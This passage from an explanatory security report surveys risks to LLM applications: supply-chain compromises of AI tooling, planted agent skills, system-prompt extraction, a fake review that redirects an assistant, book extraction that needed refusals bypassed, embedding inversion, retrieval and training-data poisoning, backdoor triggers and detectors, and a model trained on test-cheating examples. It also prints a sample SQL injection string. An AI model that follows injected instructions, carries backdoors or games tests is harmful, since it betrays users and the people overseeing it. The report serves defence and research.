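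An attack in October 2026 tested several of these protections. It compromised LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects software to AI models. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports the project's explanation. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories on GitHub.

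On 21 October the attacker released a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used compromised tokens both to submit and to approve the malicious packages. The release stayed on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin, and within four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the malware used Python's startup hooks. These made it run whenever Python started on the machine, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM.

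Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, explains that the malicious release had a valid signature because the attacker pointed LiteLLM's official release system at a lookalike repository, and the system built, signed and published the code there. The signature showed that the package came from LiteLLM's release system, but not that the code was clean. A hash would not have helped anyone who first recorded it from the malicious version. Developers who had pinned an earlier version, however, would not have received the new one. Neely also notes that nobody yet knows how many systems installed the malicious release, and asks whether a typical firm could list the systems that used such a component and the keys it would have to change. An inventory would provide the list of systems.

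When administrators pin a server to one version, its developer also has to pin the other packages it relies on. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. In these tests, pinned servers silently downloaded new versions of those packages.

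In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a more basic fault in four leading coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini). According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, an attacker could replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one, which the agent would install automatically. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the agents requested the pinned version but did not check that the code they received matched it. This was an ordinary programming error, and AIR told users to update their agents.

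An earlier experiment by AIR exposed a problem that is harder to fix with an update. AIR published a harmless fake skill (a skill is a text file of instructions that gives an agent a new ability). *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. The skill told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that AIR changed the instructions at that address after the skill had passed review. The skill file itself did not need to change, so checking its hash would not have revealed the switch. A firm can refuse skills that load instructions from elsewhere, or keep its own fixed copy of everything they load. AIR sells security products and has an interest in alarming results, but the method needs no special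 access and would be easy for a criminal to repeat.

### Hidden context exposure

Some developers have treated the system prompt and other text meant only for the model as a safe place for secrets. SecureFlag gives the example of a system prompt that contains an API key for an outside service. Anyone who extracts the prompt can use the key without going through the application.

Outsiders can often extract system prompts. *Just Ask* (2026) reports recovering them from all 41 models it tested. OWASP, as quoted by Invicti, now tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context, and that its contents "should not be considered a secret".

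Developers can protect the API key by moving it into the code that carries out tool calls. When the email assistant needs a client's record, the model outputs a tool call that names the record. The code adds the key, contacts the service and returns only the record. The model never receives the key, so no prompt can make the model reveal it.

Access rules should move out of the prompt and into ordinary software for a similar reason. Suppose the assistant's prompt says that only the personnel department may see salary files. The model then has to judge who is asking and whether some exception applies, and an attacker can try to persuade it to decide wrongly. If the file server checks the user's account instead, the attacker can't get the files by persuading the model.

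Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested an access rule of this kind on a concert website they built for the test. Its assistant could fetch web addresses, and the system prompt listed the permitted ones and told the model to refuse all others. The rule stopped every attack the researchers typed into the chat, on all seven models. They then planted a fake customer review claiming that the list now included a private administration page. When an innocent user asked about reviews, Llama 3.3 fetched the private page in all ten trials, while the other six models never did.

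The rule's effect varied by model. Without it, Llama 3.3 fetched the page in six of ten trials and GPT-oss in five, so the rule protected GPT-oss completely and may have made Llama more likely to fetch the page. Ten trials within one conversation are too few to be sure of the effect on Llama. Still, a developer who relies on such a rule has to retest it whenever the model changes. The researchers recommend letting the model supply only a concert's identifier and having the code build the address from it. Then the model cannot request the private page, whichever model the developer uses.

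After developers move secrets and rules into code, attackers may still extract the rest of the system prompt. SecureFlag notes that an attacker who learns the names of the tools and the values they accept can aim later injections more precisely. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that a recovered system prompt made later attacks on agents considerably more effective. A company may also regard its prompt as a trade secret, and no one can currently promise to protect it from a determined user.

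### Why the fixes work, and what would show that they fail

In most of these fixes, deterministic code outside the model makes the final check, such as comparing two customer numbers, counting tokens or matching a hash. An attacker has to find an error in the check or a place where the developer left it out, rather than just reword the attack. Programmers can search for both with the methods they use on any other software. The supply chain is a partial exception, because code can verify that a component is the one the developer chose, but a person still has to decide whether to trust its supplier.

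Repeated incidents in which firms applied the fixes correctly and still suffered serious harm would be evidence against the fixes themselves. For example, a bill might exceed an enforced cap, or a database might return a stranger's order despite the ownership check. Plugin4Shell comes fairly close, but the agents in that case had skipped the verification that pinning depends on. Judging the fixes requires knowing whether the protection was in place in each incident, not just how many incidents occurred.

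There is better evidence that developers leave the protections out. Zhang and colleagues read all the code in 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and related software. Only 17 enforced any of the four kinds of limit the researchers had tested, and one of those 17 limited cost. Some of the other repositories may depend on limits elsewhere, since the maintainers of the Python toolkit for MCP told the researchers that the application is responsible for controlling what returns to the model. Safe file formats have also spread slowly. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), only 6.6% of models had adopted safetensors, which appeared in 2022.

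Public warnings have not been enough either. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracks 16,977 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that a security database had listed as unsafe. Public code still referred to 3,757 of them, in more than 5,000 repositories. In the usage patterns they analysed, the researchers found no code that verified where a model came from. A listed model is not necessarily malicious, and some of these repositories may be abandoned experiments, so the figures do not measure how many companies run unsafe models in their products. But they suggest that developers will often fail to apply a fix that each of them has to remember. Nguyen and colleagues want the software frameworks that load models to be secure by default, which would protect developers who never read the warnings.

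## Leaks, poisoned data and false outputs: risks with partial fixes

Ordinary code can only partly address four other risks on the OWASP list: sensitive information disclosure, vector and embedding weaknesses, data and model poisoning, and misinformation. Code can restrict which files the email assistant opens, but it is much less able to check what the model memorised in training, whether someone planted a hidden behaviour in it, or whether a fluent answer is true.

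### Sensitive information disclosure

Access control, such as a file server that checks the user's account, keeps forbidden files from reaching the model, but it has no effect on what the model learned in training. A model has memorised a text if its weights encode the text well enough for someone to recover it. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that text exactly or almost exactly. The usual test gives the model 50 tokens of known training text and checks whether it continues with the next 50.

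In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In one run per model, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, which refused at first, but not those of Gemini or Grok. The experiments covered eleven books, and most recovered 10% or less.

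All four models are now more than a year old, but the results show that a product's safeguards can fail to prevent the extraction of memorised text. They don't show that a stranger could extract a particular person's private letter, because a famous novel probably appears in training data many times, while a letter may appear only once.

A firm's simplest protection against leaks is to keep confidential documents out of training. If a law firm fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on its clients' files, anyone who uses the model can try to extract them, and the firm cannot restrict access to individual facts in the weights. The firm can instead keep the files in a retrieval store and set permissions on each one. But some developers, such as a hospital that wants a model trained on patient records, need the model itself to learn from sensitive data.

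Differential privacy is the main technique for such cases. It limits how much any one training example can affect the result. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

In words, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained under this guarantee, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose a model that never trained on a certain passage would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the phone number in it. Since e² is about 7.4, training on the passage could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million.

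To hide the contribution of any single example, the training software works out how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the total (*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, 2026), but the noise also makes rare facts hard to learn.

Training with privacy protections greatly reduces accuracy. The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of a similar model trained without these protections and those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

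| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |

Google estimates that private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier, but it checked about a million training passages and detected no memorisation. The privacy guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens and treats each copy of a repeated document as a separate example, so it is weaker for information that appears in many places.

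Training a model with differential privacy can also make it produce more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopaedia articles, split the articles into single claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of the claims from VaultGemma, a private model, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. The private model replaced rare facts it had failed to learn with false ones instead of leaving them out. The researchers think the noise added in training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

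They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared only once per pass through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, GPT-2 learned none of the facts, even when they appeared 60 times. A hospital that trained a model with strong privacy for its patients might therefore find that the model had learned little from their records.

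In *LLM-CEG* (2026), private training reduced leakage and also improved the model's predictions on general text. But the non-private model had nearly memorised its training data, so other ways of limiting memorisation might have helped as much. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that, in two basic language-learning tasks, this form of privacy need not slow the rate of learning. The performance losses from private training may therefore come partly from current methods. Private training also protects against an attacker who has the model's weights, whereas users of a hosted chatbot see only its answers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* identifies this mismatch. A guarantee that covered only the answers might reduce performance less.

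### Vector and embedding weaknesses

A retrieval store holds passages copied from documents, and the copies don't automatically keep the permissions of the originals. The developer has to store a list of permitted readers with each passage. When a user searches, the code filters out every passage that the user isn't allowed to read before it ranks the rest. The code also has to update the store when a person loses access or someone deletes the original.

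These permissions control searches, so they don't help if someone steals the stored embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers, but they can sometimes be turned back into the original text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained models to do this. From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions of 60 to 80 characters exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing, and 24.5% of general instructions. Stored passages are usually much longer and should be harder to recover in full, since the same quantity of numbers has to represent more text. But even a partial reconstruction could reveal a patient's name and illness.

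An attacker needs both the embeddings and the model that produced them, according to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026). Anyone can pay to use a commercial embedding model, so the firm has to protect the embeddings. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) lists a hacked database, a curious storage provider and interception between components as ways to obtain them. A firm that already encrypts its documents and restricts access to them can protect the embeddings the same way.

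Disguising the embeddings themselves has worked less well. One proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number *k*. Search still works because it compares only the directions of embeddings. But an attacker can cancel *k* by dividing each embedding by its own length, so *Shadow Queries* concludes that the defence has no effect in practice. Other proposals add random noise, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* describes an attack that tries to remove the noise before rebuilding the text.

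Noise can also spoil search results. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to a search's similarity scores, with a differential privacy guarantee. With ordinary retrieval, Gemma 3 12B answered 55.46% of test questions correctly. With private scores at ε = 1, it answered 39.44% correctly, fewer than the 46.36% it answered with no retrieval. Accuracy mostly recovered at ε = 100, but the guarantee is then very weak, because e^100 is about 10^43.

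A third problem is that attackers can plant false documents in the store an assistant searches for answers. Suppose a company's store includes messages from suppliers, and an attacker sends one titled "How to pay Northfield Paper" with false bank details. The title closely matches what an employee would ask, so the search ranks the message first and the assistant repeats the details. Reading permissions don't help, because the employee is allowed to read the message. A filter for injected instructions may miss it too, because the message contains only a false statement.

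The firm can limit who may add documents and can show the source of each answer. It can also have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine only the points that recur. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes this defence in its account of earlier work. If four genuine passages give the old account number and one planted passage gives the new one, the combined answer keeps the old number. The defence fails if the attacker plants enough passages, or if only one passage answers the question, as often happens with a company's internal documents.

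### Data and model poisoning

A developer can record where training data came from, restrict who may change it, and refuse models from unknown suppliers. But suppliers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. A supplier may therefore sign and release a poisoned model without knowing it.

The usual worry is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, an attacker might want the email assistant to behave normally until a message contains an odd phrase, then forward the user's files.

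In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, regardless of model size (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, including repeated runs, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data.

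The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An individual could write that many web pages, but the model's supplier would also have to collect them for training.

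The backdoor in this experiment only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In a product, that would be a nuisance, but far less serious than forwarding files. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether such a backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor.

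Later work addressed both gaps. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoors survived the post-training, though these models are still far smaller than the ones behind commercial agents.

An attacker who can reach the post-training data needs to poison only a few examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack succeeded on over 90% of prompts that contained the trigger and almost never on prompts without it.

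#### Why clean data may not help

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data to poisoned training data made the poison work instead of diluting it. They told one copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second copy trained on the resulting 5,000 examples, which contained no German, and never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

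Clarke and colleagues suggest that in the poisoned lists the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together. The model finds it easier to connect German with the task, and this has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without Michael and without any influence from German, so the name becomes the better explanation. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the behaviour that passes to the new model:

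*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

*n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at about 3%. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions also removed the effect in the experiment.

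The same thing happened with a more worrying behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of an assistant cheating on tests, each with a system prompt that asked it to pass the test by any means. When they asked the model unrelated questions with the same prompt, 6.7% of its answers were harmful or hostile in a broader sense. The figure rose to 15.7% when four-fifths of the training examples were clean.

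The language experiments used two small models and fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in the training of a large commercial model. If it does, a firm could take the sensible precaution of training a test model on data it has bought, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoor when it mixes that data with its own clean data.

Inspecting the examples may not find the poisoned ones either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones and tried several filters, including a language model as judge. Most versions of the filters caught none. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned data can survive filtering and rewriting. Its tests included defenders who knew exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to do.

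#### Why testing cannot rule out a backdoor

Testing a model on ordinary inputs can miss a backdoor, because the attacker chooses an unusual input to trigger it. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000, there are about 10^27 possible sequences, and a tester who tried a billion each second would need around 35 billion years to try them all. The trigger also need not be a phrase. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it is the length of the input.

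*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical version of this argument. It shows how a dishonest company that trains a model for a client could build in a backdoor based on a digital signature. The company can alter any input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the model then gives whatever answer the company wants. Finding such an input without the secret key would require breaking the signature scheme. The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions and concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. It also assumes that the attacker controls the training. Someone who can only plant web pages has much less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that someone who can examine the whole model could probably detect backdoors made by poisoning data.

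Detectors exploit flaws in real backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three of them: poisoned models tend to reveal some of the examples used to poison them, pay unusual attention to the trigger, and often respond to a fragment of it. The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious pieces and tests them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still pass such a test about 5% of the time. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and says the scanner works less well when the backdoor's output varies, as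 it would if the backdoor made the model write insecure code.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the trusted model learns only the normal behaviour, and the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One of their test models had a backdoor that responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, and questions about the books also produced an unusually large difference. An investigator could therefore find the trigger's topic without guessing the trigger itself. This depends on having some prompts near the trigger, and the researchers specified a few groups of these by hand because they would expect any large collection to include them.

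Both methods need the model's weights. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) needs them too. It flagged every backdoor it was tested on, but also flagged two of six clean models until the researchers adjusted the scores for differences in training. A firm that rents a model over the internet can see only its outputs. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), researchers repeatedly fed models their own outputs. This set off a backdoor in 23 of 120 combinations of prompt and model, a big improvement on just repeating the prompt, a very weak method that worked in one of 120.

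The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on these problems. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls large language models a "security crisis" because they have so many possible inputs and triggers can be so subtle. It also says that nobody can yet remove a known backdoor completely and be sure that the model is clean. The report may be too pessimistic about detection, because it appeared shortly before most of the detectors described here, but none of the newer results gives a reason to doubt what it says about removal.

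For now, a firm can choose suppliers carefully, scan open models and limit what any model can do. Limiting what a model can do works against both backdoors and prompt injection, since neither attack can make an assistant send files to strangers if it has no way to send them.

### Misinformation

A model that has learned little about a subject can still write a confident sentence about it. Ramesh and colleagues summarise a theory by Kalai and Vempala that explains why some of these sentences will be false. For facts with no pattern to them, such as birthdays, it gives an approximate lower limit:

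rate of false statements ≳ (share of facts that appear exactly once in training) − (miscalibration)

Miscalibration is the gap between a model's probabilities and the true frequencies of facts. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is a good estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a well-calibrated model puts about 20% of its probability on birthdays that are not in the data. Nothing in the data shows which of those are right, so nearly all of that probability goes to wrong dates, and about one in five of the birthdays the model generates will be false. Overconfidence in facts that are in the training data can lower this error rate.

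The limit applies to a model that always states a birthday. A model could decline to answer instead, but many tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests will teach it to guess.

Grounding reduces the problem by giving the model relevant documents and telling it to answer from them. In the *ScoreShield* tests without added noise, retrieval raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B from 45.87% to 55.46%, and that of the larger Gemma 3 27B from 40.17% to 60.92%. When the researchers supplied the right passages directly, the two models reached 72.09% and 72.82%. Better search would therefore help a good deal, but both models got more than a quarter of the questions wrong even with the right passages.

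A second program can catch some of the remaining errors by splitting the answer into claims, comparing each one with the source and removing those that the source does not support. If 10% of claims are wrong and the checker catches four-fifths of them, 2% of the original claims are still wrong when they reach the user. The checker also makes mistakes. Ramesh and colleagues compared an automatic checker with human readers on whether a source supported a claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the checker and the human readers agreed at between 0.23 and 0.49, while two human readers agreed at 0.57 and 0.73. The checker was a small model, and a better one would probably score higher. But even a perfect checker would let through the planted bank details, because the source contains them.

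A model's error rate depends so much on the questions that no single figure describes it. Gemma 3 1B, writing science articles from memory, got about half its claims wrong. The Gemma models that were given the right passages failed on 27% to 28% of questions. These are small open models, and the leading commercial ones should do considerably better on the same tests. A firm still has to measure the rate on its own questions, since a model that excels at general knowledge may do badly on questions about the firm's contracts.

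Some people doubt that false outputs belong on a list of security risks. A model can give a wrong answer without an attacker being involved or any access rule being broken. Every application has errors, and if each one counts as a vulnerability, the word stops being useful. Developers also reduce errors with accuracy tests and better search, which security teams don't usually handle.

The other side can point to the incident record, where misinformation ranked far higher than its final place of seventh, as Invicti notes. Attackers can also exploit predictable errors. If a coding assistant keeps recommending a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for developers to install it. The planted message about Northfield Paper is an attack that produces only a false answer.

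The second argument is stronger when a person or program acts on the output without checking it. If a lawyer reads a wrong summary alongside the original, the error is a quality problem. If software pays an invoice because the model's output wrongly marked the account number as correct, it matters little to the firm whether the error was accidental or someone caused it deliberately. Confirming new bank details by telephone protects against both.

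### What would move each risk to "solved"

To solve sensitive information disclosure, researchers still need to show that a large model trained with a strong privacy guarantee can perform about as well as one trained without it. The guarantee would have to cover everything the data contains about a person, including repeated copies, and not just single passages. A firm can already reduce the risk to its own documents by keeping its secrets out of the training data.

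Fixing vector and embedding weaknesses would require a method that keeps search accurate while making stolen embeddings useless, even to an attacker who knows the method. It would also require a proven limit on how much a given number of planted documents can change an answer, including an answer that depends on a single source.

Of these risks, data poisoning is the furthest from being solved. The most convincing result would be a proof that no set of, say, 10,000 planted documents could give a model a new harmful behaviour. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* offers the first such guarantees for text generation, including tool calls, but they cover only the later stages of training, not the initial training on web text. A weaker result would be a detector that finds nearly all backdoors in models of commercial size, with few false alarms, even after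 attackers have tried to design backdoors that evade it.

LLMs will probably always produce some misinformation, because any model that answers open questions will sometimes be wrong. A model that reliably declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong could reduce errors to a tolerable rate. To show this, researchers would need to report how often the model declines and how often its answers are wrong, using new questions from the field in which a firm plans to use it. A model that gets one answer in 10,000 wrong but declines half the questions may suit a pharmacist but be useless for customer support.

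## Whether a model can ever reliably separate instructions from data

The two remaining OWASP risks are prompt injection and excessive agency. Excessive agency would matter much less if models never followed instructions from strangers. David C and Schneier doubt that anyone can build such a model. In 2026 several researchers tried to prove that it is impossible, while others built models that receive information about the source of each piece of text through a separate channel.

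### Why the database fix does not carry over

Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting the visitor's text into a command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name turns this into

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer.

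With a parameterised query, the website sends `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?` and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database works out the structure of the command from the first part alone, so nothing the visitor enters in place of the `?` can change the command. If the visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody.

A language model has no separate slot for data. Instructions and emails reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it looks up every token in the same table of embeddings. "Send" gets the same embedding whether the user or a stranger wrote it. The model then predicts the next token from the whole sequence, so the command is never fixed before the email arrives. People use language models because they can work out what to do from ordinary language, which is also what emails are written in.

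### The confused deputy

An ordinary confused deputy might be a company's printing service that can read every file on a server. A clerk who isn't allowed to open the salary file asks the service to print it, and the service does. Every print request comes from a known account, so the programmer can easily fix this by making the service check the clerk's permissions instead of its own.

To repair the email assistant in the same way, its developer would need to know whose words led to each tool call. But each call depends on all the tokens together, and the model keeps no reliable record of which ones caused it. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy".

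Developers use tags to mark whether each part of a model's input comes from the user, a tool or another source, and in current systems the software adds these tags in a form that outsiders cannot write. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the tags affect the way a model represents text internally. They put identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. They then gave the model real user messages inside tool tags, which is roughly what happens when a model reads an email that contains a command. In four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifier still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from the user.

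The models were responding to how the text sounded. Attackers could also claim that the text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time for the group of commands that looked least like user text to the classifier and 70% for the group that looked most like it. Larger commercial models may do better. The experiment also suggests that the models had a trustworthy label but gave it too little weight, which may be easier to fix than having no label.

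### A proof from shared representations

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training cannot guarantee a fix. Their proof starts with a guessing problem. An observer sees one representation, the list of numbers a model computes for a piece of text, and guesses whether the text was trusted or untrusted. If both are equally likely, even the best observer is wrong with probability

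*P* = ½(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between two probability distributions, here those of the representations of trusted and untrusted text. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical and the observer can do no better than chance, to 1, when they don't overlap and the observer is always right.

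Pant and colleagues counted how often each token appeared in a collection of system prompts and in a collection of user messages. With Llama 3.1's tokens, the two distributions overlapped by 0.517. TV is 1 minus the overlap, or 0.483, so *P* for single tokens is ½ × 0.517, or about 0.26. An observer who sees one token without its context would get its source wrong about a quarter of the time.

That is unsurprising, since "the" and "send" appear in both collections. But in a model's later layers, the representation of "send" also reflects the surrounding words and tags. The proof assumes without argument that the trusted and untrusted distributions of these representations overlap. By the formula, any overlap makes TV less than 1 and the error greater than zero, so the assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion.

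Pant and colleagues support the assumption with measurements from Llama 3.1 8B, where system prompts and user messages moved apart in the early layers and partly came together again near the output. However, the statistic they used can be small even for distributions that do not overlap. Ye and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, but it covers only four existing models, not every model that someone could build.

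The second half of the proof is about wording. A secure model should make the same decision about a tool call even if an attacker rephrases a message, encodes it or adds meaningless characters. Any message has infinitely many such variants and training can include only some of them, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. This is correct, but the proof's conclusion that the model fails on one of the remaining variants does not follow, because what the model learned in training may well carry over to them. When the researchers tried five attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both models refused all five, though the attacks changed the length and phrasing of the models' answers.

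The theorem also does not apply to designs that enforce separation. Such a design could process instructions and data in separate encoders, keep untrusted text from reaching the computations that choose actions, attach a source tag that survives every layer, or run a policy check outside the model. The limit *P* = ½(1 − TV) therefore applies to one common architecture, and the paper recommends building others.

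### A proof about filters

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a filter that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. They prove that such a filter cannot simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe.

Suppose, for example, that each prompt is a number from 0 to 1 that also measures its risk, and only prompts below 0.5 are safe. The filter must leave every safe prompt unchanged, even 0.4999. If the filter is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, because any other result would be a sudden jump from the results just below it. The filter therefore lets through 0.5, which does not count as safe. The same argument works in any connected space of prompts, and the researchers verified the proof with the proof checker Lean.

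The failure may be trivial, though. A filter could turn every prompt above 0.5 into the prompt at exactly 0.5. This filter would be continuous, and it would prevent all real harm if that harm only began at 0.6. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the failure in their theorem is harmless when behaviour at the threshold is benign.

They also prove a stronger result: if risk rises steeply enough compared with how fast the filter can reduce it, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. Their experiments provide little evidence that this matters in practice. They mapped the responses of GPT-3.5 Turbo onto a grid with 66 unsafe cells. One filter changed nothing, so all 66 stayed unsafe. Another moved prompts along lines of nearly equal risk. A filter that could move each prompt up to eight steps across the grid left no unsafe cells. That filter was not continuous, so the result does not contradict the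 theorem, but it suggests that giving up continuity can help a great deal.

Many real filters are not continuous, so the theorem does not cover them. A classifier with a cut-off may pass one message and replace a nearly identical one with a refusal. On the line, a filter that leaves everything below 0.5 alone and sends everything else to 0 makes every output safe. The theorem also does not cover blocklists, checks on the model's output, human review, or changes to the model's training or architecture.

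Text also consists of separate tokens, with no smooth path between prompts, so Bhatt and colleagues add a version for finite sets of prompts. A filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all outputs safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every attack with "message removed" does this deliberately. This mainly means that developers should log messages before filtering them, because nobody can reconstruct the attack afterwards.

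A filter that the theorem does not apply to can still fail to recognise an attack. The theorem does not address this difficulty because it treats the risk of every prompt as already known.

### No guarantee is different from an easy attack

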